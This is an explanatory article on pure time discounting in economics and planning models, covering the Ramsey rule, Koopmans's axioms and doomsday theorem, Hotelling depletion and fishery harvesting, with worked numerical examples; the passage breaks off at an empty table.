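# How time discounting affects whether planning agents exhaust resources, risk catastrophe or resist shutdown

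## What is pure time discounting, and what does it mean to hasten an end?

Time discounting is the practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. A person discounts if they would rather have a good meal today than an equally good one next year, and so does a government that counts a life saved in 2100 for less than a life saved now. Economists have studied the practice since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain how much people and nations save. An agent that cares little about later rewards also has little reason to give anything up now to keep those rewards possible. It may therefore empty a mine or a fishery early, accept a gamble that could ruin it, or do nothing to stop someone from switching it off. Economists have worked out in some detail under what conditions it does so, and part of that work applies to software agents, whose designers often use the same arithmetic.

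Pure time discounting means giving a later reward less weight only because it is later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) calls this "time preference", the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility, where utility is the economists' measure of how good an outcome is for whoever gets it. The paper uses "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive.

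### The discounted sum

In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea the form that most economists have used since. Let c(t) be consumption at time t, and u(c(t)) the utility it brings. The planner ranks plans by the total

W = ∫ e^(-ρt) u(c(t)) dt,

with the integral running from now into the future. The discount rate ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rate at which the weight on utility falls. If ρ is zero, every moment counts the same. If ρ is 2 per cent a year, utility 35 years away has about half the weight of utility today, and utility a century away about an eighth. Samuelson claimed very little for this formula. As Frederick and colleagues recount, he thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. They put its success down largely to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest.

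When time comes in steps, the total becomes

W = u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one step ahead. The two forms agree when γ = e^(-ρ), or equivalently ρ = -ln γ, so a more impatient agent has a higher ρ and a lower γ. (Some economists write γ = 1/(1+ρ), which makes almost no difference at low rates.) Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use this conversion to compare economics with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers of these programs mostly choose γ for computational convenience.

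A discount factor γ is easier to picture as a length of time. Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward now and at every later step, forever, and let S be the discounted value of this stream. Everything after the first unit is the same stream delayed by one step, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1-γ). This number is called the effective horizon. The endless stream is worth 10 steps of reward when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Despite the name, rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.98 the effective horizon is 50 steps, but more than a third of the stream's discounted value comes after the fiftieth step.

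### Impatience, danger and growing wealth

Someone who is not impatient may still put less weight on a later benefit because they might not live to receive it. John Rae, the Scottish economist whom Frederick and colleagues credit with founding the subject in 1834, observed that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts and that people in safe trades and healthy countries tend to be frugal. A constant chance of not surviving to the next step enters the discounted sum exactly as ρ does, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether an agent discounts because of danger or impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the risk of not surviving as the most important origin of discounting, ahead of impatience.

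Growing wealth is another reason to discount future goods. If people will be richer in fifty years, an extra unit of consumption will add less to their utility then than it would now, so even a planner with no impatience would rather deliver it today. Such a planner discounts goods but gives a unit of utility the same weight whenever it comes.

The Ramsey rule separates these things. It goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), in which the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Suppose a planner gives up one unit of consumption now and invests it at interest rate r. After a time t it has grown to e^(rt) units. Each of those adds u'(c(t)) to utility, where u' is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption, and the planner weights that gain by e^(-ρt). If the original plan was the best one,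 neither this swap nor its reverse can improve it. The utility lost now must therefore equal the discounted utility gained later, so marginal utility falls at the rate r - ρ along the best plan.

Now let consumption grow at rate g, and let η (eta) be the percentage by which marginal utility drops when consumption rises by one per cent. Marginal utility then falls at the rate ηg. Setting the two expressions equal gives

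r = ρ + ηg.

The interest rate that just makes waiting worthwhile equals ρ, the rate of pure impatience, plus ηg, an allowance for wealth growing at rate g. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

Policy debates often call r "the discount rate" as well, so an argument that seems to be about impatience can turn out to be about something else. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, tabulates the values that different authors have used. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used ρ = 0.1 per cent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 per cent, which gives r = 1.4 per cent a year. William Nordhaus, in 2008, used ρ = 1 per cent, η = 2 and g = 2 per cent, which gives r = 5 per cent. A benefit a century away keeps about a quarter of its weight at Stern's rate and less than one per cent at Nordhaus's.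 Impatience accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates, and the rest comes from assumptions about how rich people will become and how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

The rule can be rearranged as g = (r - ρ)/η, so consumption shrinks if the planner's impatience, ρ, exceeds the return on saving, r. Ramsey worked through this case for a community that earns a fixed rate of interest. Its consumption falls towards bare subsistence, and on the way it uses up all its capital and borrows as much as anyone will lend. If capital instead earns more as it becomes scarcer, the decline can stop once the return has risen to ρ, leaving the community poorer but not ruined.

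### Should anyone discount utility?

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", and he opened his paper by assuming that the planner does not do it. He nevertheless allowed discounting in part of the analysis, but insisted that the rate be constant. At about three quarters of one per cent a year, utility now counts for twice as much as utility a century later and four times as much as utility two centuries later. If the rate were instead higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 with those in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. Successive generations would then disagree about the same choice even though they supposedly shared the same preferences.

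He may have felt differently in private. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he seems to have been quite content to discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed a personal discount rate while the paper was about the rate a society should use, and the two can differ without contradiction.

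The best-known formal case for discounting came three decades later, in Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Koopmans assumed that a utility function over endless programmes of consumption is continuous, stationary and sensitive to changes in the programme, that there is a best and a worst programme, and that periods do not complement one another. From these five postulates he derived impatience, at least for certain broad classes of programmes.

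The last two conditions do most of the work, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give them a cleaner form:

- Independence: the trade-off between today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes afterwards.
- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else up by one step leaves their ranking as it was.

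The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates stationarity with apples. A planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Independence and stationarity lead to a constant discount factor roughly as follows. Independence, which stationarity extends from one pair of periods to the next, lets the planner's ranking be written as a sum with one term for each period. Stationarity also makes the step from the first period to the second the same as the step from the second to the third, so each term's weight is the same multiple, γ, of the weight before it. γ must be below 1. Otherwise a small improvement in every period would add up to an infinite gain, and the remote future would outweigh everything nearer, which Bleichrodt and colleagues rule out by a separate condition. They prove that the conditions fix γ uniquely. They also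 repair two faults in Koopmans's original work. He never stated which programmes his ranking covered, and he did not foresee that his axioms force utility to be bounded.

This does less to justify impatience than economists have sometimes supposed. Frederick and colleagues stress that Koopmans did not offer the model as psychologically or ethically plausible, and he conceded that independence is not very realistic. For example, whether someone wants Italian food tonight may well depend on what they ate yesterday. The HET Website still finds an ethical point in the sensitivity postulate, because a planner who never discounts could starve one generation for a minuscule gain to every later one. That is a real worry about endless futures, but the theorem puts γ below 1 without saying how far below. Perhaps the most powerful practical reply, which Greaves reports from the economist Partha Dasgupta,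 is that an arbitrarily small positive rate is enough. The mathematics allows a rate of 10^(-100) per cent a year, and a planner that patient would behave, over any period worth discussing, as if it did not discount at all.

The ethical debate has continued since. Greaves's list of Ramsey's allies includes Henry Sidgwick, Arthur Pigou, Robert Solow and, more recently, John Broome and Dasgupta. Roy Harrod, another ally, bluntly called discounting a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). Some who share Ramsey's view still allow for the chance that there will be no future people to benefit. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern call this "extinction discounting" in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020).

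Kenneth Arrow argued against a zero rate because it would require people now alive to save too much. By his calculation, under plausible-looking assumptions, they would have to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. Ramsey had met the same difficulty in 1928, when his illustrative figures implied that a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Dasgupta and others answer that the problem is the assumed utility function, and that a higher η lowers the required saving. This seems right, but it makes the case for a zero rate depend on the value of η, which economists also dispute.

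### Reaching the end sooner

We can ask what a discounting planner will do without settling the ethics of discounting. Studying endings precisely requires a model in which a process can end, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning researchers use "model" to mean the transition probabilities and reward function, whereas economists would expect it to mean preferences, beliefs and constraints. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted reward.

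A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward. Extinction, total exhaustion of a resource and permanent shutdown are examples. A higher discount rate *hastens* a terminal state if, all else equal, it makes the optimal plan reach that state earlier or with higher probability. An impatient agent may reach a terminal state as a side effect of pursuing something else, without wanting the state itself.

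Suppose a process is running, and at each step the agent can either continue, which gives a reward of 1 unit and leaves the process running, or take 50 units once, which ends the process for good. Continuing forever is worth 1/(1-γ), the effective horizon. The agent therefore ends the process when 1/(1-γ) is less than 50, which happens when γ is below 0.98.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ per step | Worth of continuing | Best plan |
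|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10 | take 50 and end |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 50 | either |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 100 | continue for ever |

Continuing for a while and then taking the 50 cannot beat the better of two simpler plans, taking the 50 now or continuing forever. Taking it after n steps is worth (1-γⁿ) × 1/(1-γ) + γⁿ × 50, which is a weighted average of the values of those two plans. The optimal time to end therefore jumps from "now" to "never" as γ rises past 0.98.

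The threshold depends on the prize as much as on the agent. With a prize of 5 units instead of 50, even the agent with γ = 0.9 continues, and with a prize of 200, even the agent with γ = 0.99 ends the process at once. Continuing is worth something only because the running state yields more (1) than the ended state (0). A low discount factor makes an agent destructive only when destruction brings an early gain.

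In other problems, the end comes gradually earlier as the discount rate rises. Tannira and Bettencourt reduce a wide range of them to one rule, which is to wait while the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a prize starts at zero, grows by the same amount every year and can be collected only once, its growth rate after t years is 1/t. The best time to collect it is therefore after 1/ρ years, where ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the agent waits 20 years, and at 10 per cent it waits 10.

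Impatience can delay an end as well as hasten it. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) prove general theorems on how discount rates affect decisions to stop, and they warn that in some settings "a more patient agent stops earlier". Suppose that continuing brings a reward of 10 units now and an unavoidable loss of 12 units two steps later, after which the process ends anyway, while stopping now brings nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the loss to 9.72 and continues, while one with γ = 0.99 discounts it to only 11.76 and stops at once.

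## Does discounting bring forward the exhaustion of a finite resource?

People can burn a barrel of oil only once, so the main thing to decide about a fixed stock is when to use it. The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out the basic rule in 1931. Suppose a planner has a stock R of oil that costs nothing to extract, and let c(t) be the amount people use at time t. The swap argument behind the Ramsey rule applies here too, except that oil in the ground does not grow, so on the best plan a barrel adds the same discounted utility whenever people use it. As long as the oil lasts, therefore,

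e^(-ρt) u'(c(t)) = a constant.

Marginal utility has to rise at the discount rate ρ to offset the discounting of later use. An extra barrel is worth more to people when they use fewer, so use has to fall over time. A more impatient planner wants use to fall faster and, because the stock is fixed, uses more at the start.

Whether the oil ever runs out depends on how much people value the last of it. If η in the Ramsey rule is constant, marginal utility grows without limit as use approaches zero, so the planner never uses all of it. Use falls at the rate ρ/η. With η = 1, the planner uses a fraction ρ of the remaining oil each year, so half the stock is gone after 69 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent and after 14 years at 5 per cent.

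Suppose instead that people can do without oil if they have to. Let u'(c) = 1 - c, so that nobody wants more than one unit a year and the first drop has a marginal utility of 1. The oil now runs out at a definite date, when marginal utility has risen to 1 and use has fallen to zero. With s years to go, marginal utility is e^(-ρs), so use is 1 - e^(-ρs). With ten years to go, the planner uses about 0.10 units a year at a discount rate of 1 per cent and 0.39 at 5 per cent. Use is greater at the higher rate for any given number of years before the end, so a given stock lasts fewer years. A stock of 50 units lasts about 120 years at 1 per cent, 69 at 5 per cent and 60 at 10 per cent. It can never last less than 50 years, because nobody wants more than one unit a year.

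Markets follow a similar rule, with the interest rate r in place of ρ. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, derive it by comparing two ways of holding wealth. The owner of a barrel of oil can leave it in the ground or sell it and buy a bond. In equilibrium both must earn the same return, so the price of oil rises at the rate r. Since r reflects expected growth as well as impatience, a country may empty its wells quickly without being impatient. A high interest rate also makes drilling equipment more expensive, which can slow extraction. Real oil fields are therefore a poor test of the effect of impatience alone.

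### When exhaustion is fatal

In these models, people survive after the resource runs out. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, supposes instead that everyone dies, and proves for one case that discounting brings that date forward. Koopmans, who had derived impatience from axioms in 1960, had given an intuitive argument for the result in a 1973 paper.

A population of constant size lives off a known stock R and needs at least m units a year to survive. All life ends at the time T when the stock runs out. Since consumption can never drop below m, T is at most R/m, and it reaches that limit only if people live at the bare minimum throughout. The planner chooses both the path of consumption and the end date T so as to maximise

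∫ e^(-ρt) u(c(t)) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to T. Nothing after T adds to the total or subtracts from it. Utility rises with consumption, but by less and less. Koopmans sets the utility of bare survival, u(m), at zero, and he assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption falls to m. The last assumption only simplifies a step in the proof.

The theorem states that for every discount rate, including zero, there is exactly one best plan. Under all of these plans consumption at the final moment is the same. Call it c*. It is the level at which

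u(c*) = c* u'(c*).

If ρ is zero, people consume c* throughout. If ρ is positive, they start above c* and their consumption falls to c* just as the stock runs out. In both cases they are still consuming more than the minimum needed to survive when they die, so the planner could have kept them alive longer but chose not to.

### The proof

Koopmans begins by fixing T and looking for the best path up to that date. Moving a little consumption from one moment to another changes the total by the difference between the discounted marginal utilities at the two moments. On the best path there can be no such difference, so

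e^(-ρt) u'(c(t)) = e^(-ρT) u'(c(T)).

This is Hotelling's rule again. Final consumption c(T) determines consumption at every earlier date, and a higher c(T) raises the whole path. If c(T) is close to m, the whole path stays close to m and uses little more than mT, which is less than R, while a large enough c(T) gives a path that uses more than R. Exactly one path between these uses exactly R.

He then shows that no other path d(t) with the same end date does as well as c(t). The curve of u bends downwards, so it lies below its tangents. Therefore u(d) - u(c) is at most (d - c)u'(c), and is strictly less wherever the two paths differ. He multiplies both sides by e^(-ρt) and integrates over time. Since e^(-ρt)u'(c) is constant, the right-hand side becomes that constant times the difference between the total amounts that d and c use. This difference cannot be positive, because c already uses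 the whole stock.

The last step lets T vary. Let V(T) be the value of the best path that ends at T. Its derivative is

V'(T) = e^(-ρT) [u(c(T)) - c(T) u'(c(T))].

The first term in the bracket is the utility of living a moment longer. The second is the utility lost because that moment uses c(T) units of the resource, which people would otherwise have consumed earlier. By Hotelling's rule, every unit is worth the same in discounted terms whenever people consume it.

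The bracket, u(c) - c u'(c), grows with c because its derivative is -c u''(c), and u'', the rate at which marginal utility changes, is negative. Near the minimum, the bracket is negative because u is close to zero and u' is very large. It turns positive at higher consumption, provided that utility flattens out enough. A later end date spreads the stock more thinly, which lowers c(T). Postponing the end date therefore raises V while T is small and lowers it once T is large, and V peaks at the one date for which c(T) = c*.

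The consumption level c* maximizes u(c)/c, the utility per unit of the resource. A planner who does not discount therefore gets the most utility from R units by consuming all of them at that level.

The discount rate does not appear in the condition for c*, because the gain and the loss from one more moment both carry the weight e^(-ρT), which cancels. Impatience affects only how consumption falls to c*. With s years to go, marginal utility is e^(-ρs)u'(c*). A larger ρ makes this lower, so consumption is higher. The last s years therefore use up more of the stock, whatever s is, and R runs out sooner, as with the oil that people could do without.

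### A numerical case

Let people need m = 1 unit a year, let the stock be R = 100, and let u(c) = √(c-1). The condition u(c) = c u'(c) becomes 2(c-1) = c, so c* = 2. Hotelling's rule then gives consumption as

c(t) = 1 + e^(2ρ(T-t)),

and the stock runs out at the T that solves

T + (e^(2ρT) - 1)/(2ρ) = 100.

The last column of the table adds up the utility of everyone who lives, without discounting it.

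| Plan | Consumption at the start | Years until the end | Total utility, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare minimum throughout | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Best plan, ρ = 0 | 2.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Best plan, ρ = 0.1% | 2.1 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Best plan, ρ = 1% | 3.2 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| Best plan, ρ = 5% | 9.8 | 21.8 | 39.4 |
| Best plan, ρ = 10% | 19.1 | 14.5 | 32.5 |

Even without discounting, the planner gives up 50 of the 100 possible years, the largest loss of time in the table. It does so because it assigns a value of 0 to a century at the bare minimum and 50 to half a century at twice the minimum. Discounting at 1 per cent removes about ten more years, while discounting at 0.1 per cent, the rate in Stern's review of climate economics, removes just over one.

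At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the population dies out 71 per cent sooner than under the patient plan, but total utility is only 35 per cent lower because the people who live consume a great deal. Someone who minds extinction only because it reduces total utility should therefore be less troubled by this planner than someone who thinks it important that humanity last a long time.

### What bare survival is worth

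These results depend heavily on setting u(m) = 0. In most of economics the zero point of utility does not matter. If every plan lasts equally long, adding 1 to the utility of every moment adds the same amount to every plan and does not change their ranking. In Koopmans's problem the planner chooses how long life goes on, so the same addition favours plans that last longer. Koopmans remarks that the zero point must be fixed somewhere whenever population size is a choice, though not necessarily where he fixed it. The earlier example of a process that an agent could end for a prize depended on the zero point in the same way.

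If bare survival is worth 1 instead of 0, so that u(c) = 1 + √(c-1), the level c* at which utility per unit is highest falls from 2 to about 1.17, and the undiscounted plan lasts 85 years instead of 50. If bare survival is worth -1, meaning that a life at the minimum is worse than no life, c* rises to about 6.8 and the undiscounted plan lasts less than 15 years. The table shows how many years the plan lasts for each combination.

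| Discount rate | Bare survival worth -1 | Worth 0 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 50 | 85.4 |
| 1% | 13.1 | 39.6 | 72.2 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 21.8 | 36.4 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 14.5 | 22.6 |

A higher discount rate shortens the time in every column, so the theorem does not depend on where the zero of utility is set, although the length of time does. A planner who does not discount and assigns bare survival a utility of -1 lasts almost exactly as long as one who discounts at 10 per cent and assigns it 0, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the date of extinction alone.

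None of these planners makes the stock last the full 100 years. Marginal utility is infinite at c = 1, so they always gain by giving up a little length of life to improve its quality. If bare survival is worth 10, the undiscounted plan lasts about 99.8 years. But someone who wants humanity to survive for as long as physically possible has to make duration itself the goal.

### Adding capital

The people in Koopmans's model can only consume their stock, not build anything that would let them manage with less of it. In 1974 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz published papers on an economy in which people can build such things. Economists now usually name this model after all four. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, lists three forces that may offset scarcity: technical change, the use of man-made capital in place of the resource,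 and returns to scale.

In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), he later listed the conditions that must all hold for a finite resource to be a serious problem. The resource must be scarce relative to current use, impossible to renew or recycle, and necessary for production or consumption. It must also have no substitute, and it must be impossible to invent one. Finally, there must be a limit to how efficiently people can use the resource, and they must already be close to it. Koopmans's model meets nearly all of these conditions by assumption. Groth and Schou (2002) suggest that the stock can also be read as environmental quality instead of a mineral, in cases where production inevitably pollutes and people can't clean up enough of the pollution.

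In the simplest version of the four economists' model, the labour force is constant and output is

Q = K^a x^b,

where K is the stock of capital, x is the flow of the resource into production, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to less than 1. In a competitive economy a and b are the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. Production needs some of the resource, but with enough capital it can manage on very little. People either consume output or invest it in more capital.

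Consumption can stay constant for ever in this economy if a is greater than b. Suppose people invest the same amount every year, so that capital, K, grows steadily, and use just enough of the resource to keep output constant. The amount they need each year is proportional to 1/K^(a/b). If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this is 1/K³, so doubling capital cuts the yearly need to an eighth. Whenever a is greater than b, the needs of all future years add up to a finite total, and people can fit that total into any stock, however small, by accepting a low enough output. If a equals b, the yearly need shrinks only as 1/K, roughly in proportion to one over the number of years elapsed, and the total is infinite. As Hamilton (1995) recounts, Solow proved that there is a path with the highest constant consumption. He reached it by applying John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members,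 here the worst-off generation.

The formula Q = K^a x^b is a borderline case because its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. This elasticity, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If it is constant and above 1, production can do without the resource and constant consumption is feasible. If it is constant and below 1, each unit of the resource supports only a limited amount of output, however much capital there is. A finite stock then supports only a finite total output over all time, so consumption must eventually fall to zero.

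We cannot tell from today's economy which of these cases applies, because the answer depends on how easy substitution is when almost none of the resource is left, as Stiglitz points out in Smith's volume. Capital might replace oil readily now and hardly at all later, or the other way round. Herman Daly and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who also wrote for the volume, thought that physical laws make natural resources essential and that the standard models need substantial amendment. Stiglitz expressly set aside long-run problems arising from thermodynamics to focus on the more immediate future. That is reasonable for studying the next century, but less so for a theorem about consumption that lasts for ever, which requires an ever larger stock of machines to run on a flow of fuel that shrinks towards zero.

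### Why consumption still falls

Even where constant consumption is feasible, a planner who discounts at a constant rate does not choose it. By the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at the rate (r - ρ)/η, where r is now the return on capital. Because the stock of the resource is finite, its use must fall towards zero. If people maintain or add to their capital, there is less of the resource for each machine, and the return on capital also falls towards zero. Once the return drops below ρ, consumption declines. The planner could keep the return up by letting capital shrink along with resource use, but output would then shrink too.

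The speed of the long-run decline is easy to work out for η = 1. Suppose that output, capital and consumption all change at the same rate g, and let τ be the rate at which technical progress raises output from given inputs. The marginal product of the resource is bQ/x, and Hotelling's rule requires it to rise at the rate r. The growth of output minus the growth of resource use must therefore equal r, and by the Ramsey rule r = ρ + g. It follows that resource use falls at the rate ρ. Putting this into the formula for output gives g = τ + ag - bρ, or

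g = (τ - bρ)/(1 - a).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 again, and no technical progress, consumption falls at a seventh of the discount rate. It halves about every 485 years at ρ = 1 per cent and about every 97 years at 5 per cent. In the model with oil alone and the same η, it halved every 69 years and every 14 years. Capital therefore slows the decline a great deal, but for any positive ρ consumption still ends up near zero, even though the economy could have kept it constant.

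Technical progress can reverse this. Consumption grows in the long run if τ is greater than bρ, which here means progress of more than 0.1 per cent a year at a discount rate of 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent a year at 5 per cent. These rates are modest, but progress has to continue at that pace indefinitely. With η = 1, progress does not change how fast the resource is used. The planner still uses a fraction ρ of what is left each year, so half of it is gone after 69 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent, or 14 years at 5 per cent, whether later generations are growing richer or poorer. Faster depletion therefore does not by itself show that later generations will be worse off.

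### Substitutes

People may lose nothing by running out of a resource if they can eventually switch to something else. Dasgupta and Stiglitz consider an invention, such as controlled nuclear fusion, that provides a perfect substitute at a known cost per unit. Suppose everyone knows the date of the invention. If the stock is large, the price of the resource rises at the rate r until it reaches the cost of the substitute, and the stock runs out just as the new technology takes over. The invention may have gone unused for years by then, because paying for fusion is wasteful while there is free oil in the ground. If the stock is small, the planner makes it last exactly until the invention arrives, and the price then drops suddenly.

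With a large stock, a higher discount rate brings exhaustion forward for the same reason as in Koopmans's model. The cost of the substitute fixes the price at the time of exhaustion, so a higher rate means a lower price, and greater use, at any given number of years before then. When the oil runs out, however, the economy only switches fuels. The argument also assumes that the cost of the substitute does not depend on the interest rate. Fusion plants would presumably be expensive to build, and if a higher interest rate raised the cost of their energy, the economy would delay the switch, which could make the oil last longer.

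Things are less simple if nobody knows when the invention will come. Let h be its hazard rate, the chance per year that it arrives given that it has not yet done so, and let q be the price to which the resource would then fall. Owners who hold on to the resource want to be paid for the risk of that fall, so until the invention arrives the price p must rise at the rate

r + h(1 - q/p).

If the invention would make the remaining stock worthless, q is zero and the full hazard rate h is added to the interest rate, just as a risk of death adds to a person's discount rate. If the stock would keep some value, only part of h is added.

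Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that uncertainty about when a substitute will be invented leads to faster depletion at first if the stock is small, and to more conservation if it is large, provided that demand is not too insensitive to price when prices are high. They call this somewhat counter-intuitive. A plausible explanation is that the owner of a small stock who knows the date must make the stock last until then, while one who doesn't know it may find that the invention comes early and makes the saving pointless. The owner of a large stock presumably worries more that the invention will come late. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also show that no single date can stand in for the uncertain one, so planners who use the average date may be badly wrong.

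Dasgupta and Stiglitz apply the idea to English history. England lost much of its forest in the sixteenth century and then turned to coal. The usual explanation is that the timber shortage drove people to improve coal mining. The two economists suggest that the causation could have run the other way, with the same order of events. Once people had better ways of mining coal, or expected them, it would no longer have paid to preserve woodland for fuel, and they would have cut it down as if it were a mineral deposit.

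*Exhaustible Resource Allocation, Intergenerational Equity, and Sustainability* is a numerical study of a market economy with both an exhaustible resource and solar energy. It uses an overlapping-generations model, in which people live for a limited time and each generation trades with the next. For the parameter values it considers, extraction, output and utility all decline until the economy reaches a steady state, and more impatient consumers exhaust the resource sooner, as a more impatient planner does in the simple oil model. The market can also use up the stock much faster than a planner with a constant discount rate would. A higher η, which means a lower willingness to shift consumption over time, speeds up depletion in this economy, whereas in the oil model it slows depletion because use falls at the rate ρ/η.

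### How many people share the stock

Koopmans kept the population constant until the end. Suppose the planner can choose its size instead. In the example where bare survival is worth zero, each person should consume 2 units a year, so the stock of 100 supports a population of size 1 for 50 years, half as many people for 100 years, or twice as many for 25. Total utility is the same in all three cases, so a planner who adds up utility without discounting has no reason to prefer a smaller population that lasts longer. Any positive discount rate makes the planner prefer more people now and an earlier end.

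Lawson and Spears (2018), in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, reach a related result in a fuller model. Planners who give more weight to the number of people normally choose a larger population. Lawson and Spears show that with an exhaustible resource and a low enough discount rate, these planners instead choose a smaller population today. This makes sense if people now alive use up resources that could support a larger number later, since a patient planner gives those later people almost full weight. In a numerical illustration based on climate change, the effect influences both the direction and the size of the best population policy under plausible assumptions.

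A growing population also makes it harder to keep consumption per head constant in the model with capital. If the population grows at a steady rate n, output has to grow at n as well. Growth in capital and labour can supply all of that except a part equal to bn, and because the flow of the resource is shrinking, technical progress has to supply more than bn. Without technical progress, consumption per head can't be kept constant if the population grows at a steady percentage rate, but it can be if population growth is slow enough. *Constant Savings Rates and Quasi-Arithmetic Population Growth under Exhaustible Resource Constraints* (2005) studies populations that grow roughly as a power of elapsed time, so that the percentage rate keeps falling. It proves that if an efficient path has constant savings rates, the population must be growing in this way, and the path is then the best one either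 for a classical utilitarian or for someone who wants the worst-off generation to do as well as possible.

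## Can it be optimal to wipe out a resource that would renew itself?

Unlike oil in the ground, a renewable stock such as a fishery can grow when left alone, so a planner can harvest it forever by taking only its growth. Whether a discounting planner does so depends mainly on how fast the stock grows compared with the discount rate.

### The marginal-growth rule

Let x be the stock of fish and f(x) the amount by which it grows in a year if nobody fishes. Suppose a planner has been holding the stock steady by catching exactly f(x), and considers leaving one more fish in the sea for good. This costs one fish now. With a larger stock, the yearly catch can then be higher by f'(x), the marginal growth rate. An endless stream of f'(x) fish a year has a discounted value of f'(x)/ρ, so leaving the fish pays if f'(x) is greater than ρ, and catching another one pays if it is smaller. The planner settles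 at the stock where

f'(x) = ρ.

This is the Ramsey rule for a planner whose consumption has stopped changing, with the marginal growth of the stock as the interest rate.

The simplest model of a growing population is the logistic one, f(x) = gx(1 - x/K). K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. From here on g stands for the intrinsic growth rate, at which a very small population grows. Marginal growth is then g(1 - 2x/K), and the rule gives

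x = (K/2)(1 - ρ/g).

A planner who does not discount keeps the stock at half the carrying capacity K, where it grows fastest. This allows the largest yearly catch that can be sustained indefinitely, known in fisheries science as the maximum sustainable yield. If g is 10 per cent, the planner keeps 0.40K at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 0.25K at 5 per cent and nothing at 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the stock is half the undiscounted level, but the yearly catch is still three quarters of the maximum.

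Suppose a planner values every fish equally and can catch any number at once. The sea is full, with K fish, and the discount rate ρ is 5 per cent. Catching everything today is worth K, and so is catching half today and then taking the maximum sustainable yield forever. Catching three quarters today and then harvesting only the growth of the remaining quarter forever is worth more, at 1.125K. Extinction becomes the best plan only when ρ reaches g, because then even a very small stock grows too slowly to make waiting worthwhile.

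Farzin and Akao (2006), in *When is it Optimal to Exhaust a Resource in a Finite Time?*, prove a version of this for planners with diminishing marginal utility. If ρ exceeds g, the best plan wipes out the stock by a definite date, provided people can do without the resource. If they can't, as with oil, the stock shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. ρ can include the yearly risk that disaster or confiscation takes the resource from its owner, so even an owner who is not impatient may exhaust it.

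### The cost of catching the last animals

Free harvesting is a poor description of whaling. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) studied an owner with no competitors and found that extinction can maximise even this owner's profit. This happens when the discount rate is high enough compared with the species' growth potential, and the price of an animal exceeds the cost of catching it even when hardly any are left. Clark concluded that it could pay to drive the blue whale to economic extinction, since whale numbers grow slowly compared with the return on other assets.

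To see how the two conditions interact, let p be the price of a fish and k(x) the cost of catching one, which rises as the stock shrinks. Leaving one more fish in the sea now costs a profit of p - k(x). In return the owner gets f'(x) more fish a year, and each of the f(x) fish in the yearly catch also becomes cheaper to find, by -k'(x). The owner settles where

f'(x) - k'(x)f(x)/(p - k(x)) = ρ.

Since k'(x) is negative, the second term adds to the return from conserving. Suppose the cost of catching a fish is inversely proportional to the stock and, when the sea is full, is a tenth of the price. Fishing then becomes unprofitable below 0.10K, so nobody takes the last tenth at any discount rate. The table shows how much the owner keeps if g is 10 per cent.

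| Discount rate | Stock kept, free harvest | Stock kept, rising cost |
|---|---|---|
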